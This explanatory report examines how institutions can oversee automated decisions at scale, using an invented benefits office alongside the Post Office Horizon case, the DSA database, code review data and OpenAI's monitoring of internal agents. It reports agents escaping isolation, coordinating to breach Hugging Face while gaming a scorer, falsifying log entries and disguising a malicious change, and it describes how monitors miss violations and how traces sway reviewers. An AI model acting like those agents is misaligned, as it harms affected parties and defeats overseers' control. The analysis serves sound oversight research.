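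The Post Office chose which records to review, often because it was already investigating the subpostmaster. Fujitsu accepted queries only from authorised Post Office staff, so a subpostmaster who suspected the system was at fault had to ask the organisation that was accusing him. The Law Gazette reports that when lawyers for Grant Allen, who ran a branch in Cheshire, requested branch data, a solicitor acting for the Post Office noted that it could cost £2,500 and declined to pursue it "unless it became unavoidable". A court sentenced Allen in 2013 over a £13,000 shortfall, and the Court of Appeal overturned his conviction in 2022.

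Access to the audit data would not have settled every case. The standard extract listed users, products, quantities and sums, and Fujitsu told the inquiry it could not confirm that this data alone would let a subpostmaster work out whether Horizon was operating correctly. Some extracts were also wrong. In one appeal, the audit data omitted transactions that had gone missing and that Fujitsu staff had later restored remotely. The Independent reported that a Fujitsu witness, Gerald Barnes, thought it "highly likely" that nobody would have noticed if the subpostmaster had not produced his own report of giro cheques.

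The Post Office's use of its query allowance over the years is unclear. By 2023 Fujitsu had identified about 2,400 queries since November 2002, which is hard to reconcile with the Post Office regularly using its full 720 a year. Either it made far fewer in some periods or Fujitsu's count is incomplete.

Inspection by sampling may have covered even less. In a freedom of information request to the Post Office, the requester stated that the auditors Ernst & Young examined about 320 of 12,000 branches in 1999, but only one in 2004 and one in 2005. If those figures are right and a fault affected 1% of branches, the 1999 sample had a 96% chance of including an affected branch, and each of the later samples had a 1% chance.

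A benefits office could end up in a similar position if a supplier keeps its logs and charges for access. At 10,000 claims a day, an allowance of 720 files a year would cover about two claims a day. The contract's rules on who may request files matter more than the size of the allowance. If claimants, tribunals and outside auditors can request files only through the office, the office decides which of its mistakes other people can investigate.

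### A record that anyone can count

In the EU, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy without undue delay to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary because platforms had previously published only totals for periods of six months or more, so outsiders could learn little about individual decisions.

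In August 2026 the European Commission counted 3,714,634,412 statements over the previous 180 days, or about 20.6 million a day. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take more than 7,000 people working full time. The total overstates the number of disputes about speech, because a few marketplaces dominate it. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, a site that summarises the data.

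Appeals are rare compared with this total. People submitted 165 million in two years, which is a rate of about 41 million per 180 days, or roughly one for every 90 statements. The comparison is loose because the periods and platforms don't match exactly. But if even 1% of the decisions nobody appealed were wrong, those mistakes would outnumber the reversals by about three to one.

Researchers can study the database because its entries consist mostly of fixed fields, which software can count. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed 353 million statements from eight social media platforms in the database's first 100 days. The study could cover every decision partly because it excluded the free-text fields, which the researchers had sampled and judged uninformative for their questions.

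Such counts do expose problems in the records. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined all 630 million statements that the eight platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness on every platform. Facebook and Instagram sent nothing for two days in late July and then caught up on 1 August. Some platforms' database entries did not match their published reports. Earlier studies had also found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but described the decisions in the database as not fully automated.

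All of these findings concern the reporting. Nobody can use the database to check whether a platform was right to remove a particular post, because the entries contain neither the post nor a link to it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that the database is meant to provide transparency at scale and must exclude personal data. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites earlier work that found platforms formally complied but left out many optional details that would have been informative.

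If a benefits office published its decisions in this form, outsiders could compare refusal rates between districts, which would help anyone investigating the postcode bias. The refusal of the cleaner's claim would appear as one row with a reason code for excess earnings. The row would accurately record the office's decision, but nothing in it would lead a reviewer to check March.

### What happens when people must approve each decision

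An office can also require an official to approve each decision before it takes effect, but the value of this review depends on how carefully the officials check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation with too little checking, and researchers who study automation warn that this bias gets worse when people can't keep up with the system they supervise.

The software industry offers the best recent measurements, because programmers normally submit each change to their code as a "pull request" for a colleague to approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they began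 to use AI, and adjusts for changes in the output of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. He et al. attribute little of the rise to the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to grow with use. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

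| Measure | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 went through without a human reviewer. By the end, there were 310, and about 99 went through without one, nine times as many. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have spread the same amount of attention over more work.

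An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a good change may need no remark. Review thinned across all pull requests, and reviewers didn't seem to give AI's work less scrutiny than the rest. After the mandate, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

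The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that many defects never lead to a reversal. A benefits office should find the figure even less reassuring, because faulty code often breaks something that users notice, while a wrong refusal produces an ordinary letter that the claimant may file away without challenging.

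The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools, and one firm can't show what is typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides a broader but shallower comparison, using the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the submitter reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Review seems to depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI wrote it. The lowest rate, under 30%, was for pull requests from people who run fleets of AI agents. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

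Suppose the benefits office assigned ten officials to approve its roughly 3,100 daily refusals. Each official would have 93 seconds per refusal, enough to read about 390 of the 8,000 words. With so little time, an official would sensibly read the letter, glance at the average and approve. A tribunal that saw those approvals in the log might give them more weight than they deserve.

The office could measure how often its officials catch wrong refusals by mixing 100 old refusals that it knows to be wrong into their queue over a month, without sending out the letters for those cases. If the officials approve 85 of them, they have caught 15, a recall of 15%. The planted cases have to resemble real mistakes, since an official who catches a missing signature may still overlook late wages. The test requires few resources, and an office that never runs it has little basis for claiming that people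 oversee its decisions.

### Whether selection is enough

One could argue that people don't need to read the whole record to oversee these systems. Financial auditors test only a selection of invoices, starting with the largest sums, and compare the company's books with statements from its bank. Courts hear a tiny fraction of disputes, and their judgments guide the rest. Offices staffed by people don't reread all of their examiners' files either, and people don't conclude from this that the offices are out of control.

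Caputo adds that one evaluation of a whole system can cover many decisions, and that AI can help courts and the public ask questions about a large record without reading all of it. Reviewing a selection of files should work even better for a single model than for a staff of examiners, because one file that shows the model misreading a rule is evidence about every similar claim.

This argument holds for common mistakes. Reviewers would find the late-wages error by reading a few hundred files, and a correction would fix it everywhere. But when the model or its instructions change, the files reviewers have already read become weaker evidence of what the agents do now.

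The comparison with financial audit is weaker for rare faults. Missing a small false invoice usually matters little, because large sums matter most and auditors can find them in the books. Refusals have no comparable measure of size, so the one wrong decision in 10,000 may leave somebody unable to pay rent while its log entry looks like all the others.

Auditors also check the books against documents that the company didn't write. Reviewers at the office can do the same with payslips, employers' letters and medical reports. A reviewer who compares the agent's trace only with the agent's letter is checking one product of the model against another, and will miss the late wages if both omit them.

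Random checks also make human examiners more careful, because somebody may check any of their files, but that prospect can't make an AI agent read payslips more closely. The checks can still influence the managers who choose the model and the supplier who wants the contract renewed, but only if somebody outside the office chooses the files. The Post Office chose which branches' data to request, and it often requested the data for prosecutions that relied on the same system.

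Courts depend on people bringing them cases. To challenge a decision by the benefits office, a claimant has to suspect a mistake, be able to get the record and have some evidence of her own. The cleaner has her employer's note, but the people whose postcode counted against them have no comparable evidence, so the office has to look for mistakes in their cases itself.

With twenty readers, the office could review 300 files a day, or 3% of its claims. It might divide these among randomly chosen files, types of claim that have gone wrong before, and cases that look suspicious because of complaints or counts from the log. If 100 files a day are random, the readers will have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one claim in 1,000 within 30 working days. For a fault that affects one in 10,000, they will need 300 working days to have the same chance, and the office will probably have changed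 its model or its instructions by then. To find such a fault in time, the office would have to use an AI to review every file and have people check the AI's reviews.

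## AI systems as reviewers of the record

An AI reviewer is a model that reads another model's traces or logs and flags cases for people. In the invented office, an AI reviewer could read all 10,000 files every day, while twenty people could read 300. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports one researcher's view that AI agents now generate too much activity for people to monitor without using more AI.

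*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI reviewers as the main oversight of the agents that AI companies use internally, and adds that companies often build these reviewers from their own models. Most of the evidence on AI reviewers therefore concerns programming and security work. A benefits office would be looking for a different kind of mistake, such as an agent misreading a rule about late wages while using only the databases and sending only the letters it is allowed to.

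### OpenAI's layers of review

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was using a reviewer based on GPT-5.4 Thinking to read its internal coding agents' work after each session ended and pass suspicious cases to people. According to LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations led to alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests. Review after a session can lead to a correction, but it can't prevent the actions under review.

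In July, agents in one of OpenAI's internal security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those evaluations. On 29 October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a much larger monitoring system. It first checks nearly everything using little computation, then uses more on the cases that remain.

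The checks that need the least compute are activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms. It is still testing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they clear to the next layer of checks. Training runs of its most advanced models and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, go straight to that layer.

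There, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, trace and tool calls. In those training runs and in Codex, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the full history, checks what the task was for, and can run code to test the evidence. One type of investigator looks for incidents that need intervention, and another for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, another automated step compares the transcript with network logs and other records, then decides whether to alert a person.

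The benefits office could copy much of this. It runs an open-weight model, so it could build probes, which a customer of a hosted model can't do without access to the model's internal activity. Its investigating agent could look up the employer's original wage return. Comparing the trace with the event log would show whether the trace described a document that the agent that decided the claim never opened. The office also has more time than a security team. The agent sent the cleaner her letter 27 seconds after it entered the refusal, but if the office held every refusal for an hour, a reviewer could read the file before the letter went out.

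A series of filters also loses some real cases at every stage. Suppose the office's probes flag 90% of bad claims, the reviewer flags 81% of the bad claims it receives, and the investigating agent and the official each recognise 90% of those that reach them. Including the random 5%, the share that the office corrects is

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) × 0.81 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Four in ten bad claims would get through, although no single layer misses more than a fifth of the bad claims it reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls its wider approach "defense in depth", which combines monitoring with alignment, isolated test environments and software that blocks actions. An action must get past several of these safeguards to do harm, so one can stop what another misses. In the review system, however, a single layer can end the review by clearing a case.

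### The replay and the September alert

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new system running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today. In September, a model in training reached the live internet without authorisation. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

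These figures are the company's own, and Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent validation of the replay. A replay is also an easier test than a new incident, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it expanded the system after July, and agents in a recording can't react to being caught. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had seen it before, but one detected case isn't enough to calculate a detection rate.

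OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. According to The Stack, Pachocki wrote in September, before OpenAI published its new design, that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack from its records

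The July attack also tested whether outsiders could work out from the records what a large group of agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files to it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

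The investigators had a copy of the message board, which they pieced together from 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged three million tokens, they contained about three billion words in total, which would take one person more than a century to read full time. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute, AI systems could in principle read them in about ten minutes.

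They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of other agents. These agents looked for patterns and picked out passages for people to inspect. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

The traces gave evidence of the agents' motive, which a log of the break-in would have left unclear. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic scorer worked, whereas early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a general way to make the scorer pass them. By the time of the attack they already knew how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

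#### How complete the records were

OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search favours agents that took part in the attack, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many did not take part. After METR raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents whose records mentioned the message board. Some of these were already in the first set.

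To check this larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts were missing small parts of an agent's work. A benefits office could run the same check by drawing 100 letters at random from its mail server and looking for the matching entries in its claims log.

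The records had other weaknesses. Most individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Just over 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had made deliberately, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. METR found no sign of larger or subtler falsification but couldn't rule it out. It also didn't know why many agents had stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

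#### How reliable the AI readers were

The larger uncertainty came from the AI readers. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check because a short passage from a trace or message made little sense without its context.

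GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewer running the same model to check the first one's work, it made the account worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

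GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no case of the model lying in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

METR thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. The resulting account is probably reliable about the main events, which left evidence in both the messages and the transcripts. It is less reliable about what individual agents intended, because the investigators often had only an AI reader's summary.

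### When the trace made a reviewer worse

The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review records from a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had sometimes broken the rules. The reviewer missed 19% of the records with a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace, according to Exame.

Exame reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 doesn't disclose how many records the comparison used or explain why the reviewer did worse. If the institute counted each record once, it used at least 35, the smallest number for which a share can round to 51% (18 of 35). Even with 35 records, a gap of 32 points would be about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the records came from many runs of nearly the same scenario, the result might not apply much beyond that scenario.

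A miss rate also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer that flags every record misses nothing, and one that becomes more reluctant to flag records when it sees the trace might also flag fewer proper ones. Without the false-positive rates, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from poorer judgment and how much from a higher threshold for flagging.

The result conflicts with most earlier findings. In OpenAI's December 2025 tests, reviewers did better with the trace in almost every setting. Exame cites research presented at the machine learning conference ICML in which traces helped reviewers find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. thezvi is otherwise pessimistic about the GPT-6.2 results but accepts that reviewers who see both traces and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

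Astra's traces may explain part of the conflict. They contain less incriminating material than those of earlier models, so a reviewer gains less from reading them but can still be persuaded by any innocent-sounding justification in them. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol fits this explanation. Length could also be responsible if a long trace distracts the reviewer from a few incriminating actions. An office could distinguish the effects of persuasion and length by giving its reviewer the same bad files with the log alone, with the log and trace, and with the log and irrelevant text as long as the trace. If the irrelevant text harmed the review as much as the trace did, length alone could explain the result.

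A review of the cleaner's claim could go wrong in the same way. A reviewer with only the log would see five payments of $950 and one of $1,550, and might well ask whether the last included late wages. A reviewer that also had the trace would see that the agent had raised the possibility of back pay and moved on, and might take this as a sign that the agent had dealt with the question.

Reviewers should still see the traces, which METR needed to understand why the agents attacked, but only after judging the actions and recording a verdict. If the office investigates every file the reviewer flags before or after reading the trace, the trace can only add to the violations caught. With the institute's figures, such a reviewer would miss at most 19% of violations. There would also be more false alarms, up to twice as many if both readings have the same false-positive rate and never wrongly flag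 the same file.

### Ten bad claims among 10,000

Suppose 10 of the invented office's 10,000 daily claims contain a serious violation, and its AI reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990. The recall figures below come from the institute's test and are used only for illustration, because a benefits claim is very different from a security simulation. An official takes 32 minutes to read the whole trace of each flagged file.

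| Each day | Recall of 81% | Recall of 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims caught | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Bad claims missed | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Proper claims flagged | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| Staff time | 58 hours | 56 hours |
| Staff time for each bad claim caught | 7 hours | 11 hours |

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common violations are. If p is the share of claims with a violation, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, it is

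r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

If one claim in 1,000 contains a violation, even a fairly good reviewer will be wrong more than nine times out of ten when it flags a claim. If 200 claims a day contained a violation, the same reviewer would catch 162 and wrongly flag 98 others, so 62% of its flags would be correct.

The reviewer is still very useful. An official reading files at random would need about 533 hours to find one of the ten bad claims, compared with 7 or 11 hours with the reviewer's help. Handling the day's flags would take seven or eight people, while reading every file would take 667.

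The two reviewers would look almost the same to a manager, because each produces a little over 100 flags a day and keeps the same number of staff busy. But over 250 working days, the weaker one would miss 1,275 bad claims and the stronger one 475. A manager couldn't see this difference in the daily workload, so the office has to measure recall separately.

False alarms account for nearly all the staff time. If the office cut its false-positive rate to 0.1% without losing recall, the stronger reviewer would flag about 18 files a day, and officials could read them in under ten hours. The office could also ask the reviewer to quote the suspicious passage and the relevant log entry. An official might then need perhaps five minutes per flag, which would cut the reading time from 58 hours to nine. However, METR found that short passages were often hard to interpret without their context, and an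 official who reads only what the reviewer selected can't easily notice what it left out.

Officials would also make mistakes. An official who has just dismissed twelve false alarms may dismiss the next alert too quickly. If officials recognised only half of the 8.1 real violations that reached them, the office would correct four of the ten bad claims.

### Shared blind spots

The institute warned of correlated failures, in which models from the same family miss the same things. This is a serious problem for an office that hopes a second reviewer will make up for the first one's weaknesses.

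Let q be the share of violations that each of two reviewers misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The share that both miss is

q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

If two reviewers each miss 19% of bad claims and their misses are unrelated, 3.6% of bad claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 11.3% get past both, and with a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. In these three cases, the office would miss about 90, 283 or 475 of its 2,500 bad claims in a working year. A supplier who tests each reviewer separately will find a 19% miss rate in all three.

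The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent whose work it reviews. If a model decides 97% of claims correctly and the office uses a second copy to check the first, it shouldn't expect the copy to catch 97% of the mistakes, because those are the claims this model tends to get wrong. A copy that misreads the rule on late wages in the same way will approve every refusal based on that misreading. Random variation between runs would expose some errors, but not a misunderstanding present in every run.

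A reviewer from another developer is less likely to have the same weaknesses, but it would probably still share some of them, because developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods. Two models from different companies might both give less weight to a handwritten letter from a claimant in a poor district. The office should therefore measure how often its reviewers miss the same violations instead of assuming that reviewers from different developers are independent.

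Limits on access can also prevent this remedy. The institute could not use other companies' models on Astra's full traces while OpenAI's temporary restriction applied, and a customer of a hosted model has no readable original trace to give a second model. The invented office could run two families of open-weight models on its own machines, which would also avoid sending claimants' medical details to a second supplier.

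Some useful checks don't involve another model's judgment. Software can compare the wages in a refusal with the employer's return, and a phone call from the cleaner contains information that neither the agent nor its reviewer had. OpenAI has described using a reasoning model to look for signs in people's reactions that an AI system has failed them, even when they haven't noticed the failure. An office could give its reviewer the notes of phone calls and appeals along with each file. This would help with the cleaner's claim, but not with the claims of people who never complain.

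### Checking the reviewer

If an office uses a second AI to check its AI reviewer, it then has to know whether the second one is reliable. More layers can catch more errors, but they don't supply correct answers to compare the results with. Someone has to provide cases whose answers people have established independently.

monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitoring. Among these are that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors can themselves be trusted. OpenAI's monitoring in July would have failed the claim about coverage, because the monitors weren't running where the attack began. An office could easily make the same mistake by reviewing ordinary claims but not the urgent ones that a separate agent decides at weekends.

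The office can test its AI reviewer with planted cases, just as it can test its officials. If the reviewer flags 81 of 100 planted violations, its recall on such cases is probably between 73% and 89%. A test this size would easily distinguish the reviewer with 81% recall from the one with 49%, but not reliably from one with 75%. The test should also include sending the flagged cases to officials, since an official who dismisses a violation the reviewer caught still makes a wrong decision.

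The planted files must look real, because models often recognise tests. In a study that Exame describes, six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of sessions in real use of Codex. Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. OpenAI found that models with high rates of what it calls metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A reviewer's score on obvious test files could be too high or too low, so changing one fact in a genuine old claim is safer than inventing a whole file.

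People who plant cases can include only the faults they have thought of. OpenAI tries to widen the range by giving auditor agents a lot of computing power to provoke misbehaviour in unfamiliar ways. The agents change the task, observe the response and try again. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would detect the misbehaviour they found. In the benefits office, an auditor agent might vary dates, employers and types of payment until the claims agent made a mistake. An official would have to confirm the mistake before the office added the case to its tests.

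Random human checks of files that the reviewer has cleared can find faults that neither people nor auditor agents thought to plant, but finding rare faults this way is slow. If officials read 100 cleared files a day and recognise every violation, they will need about 58 working days for a 95% chance of finding one that the weaker reviewer missed, or about 156 for one that the stronger reviewer missed.

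The people who choose the checks shouldn't depend on a good result. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. METR's work at OpenAI shows how difficult full independence is. OpenAI decided what was in scope, supplied the data and the AI readers, and could redact unpublished information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that its wish to encourage companies to invite such investigations affected some decisions about wording and redaction. A benefits office could avoid part of this problem by letting an audit office plant the test cases, keep the correct answers and draw the random files, so that neither the benefits office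 nor its supplier knows in advance which files will count.
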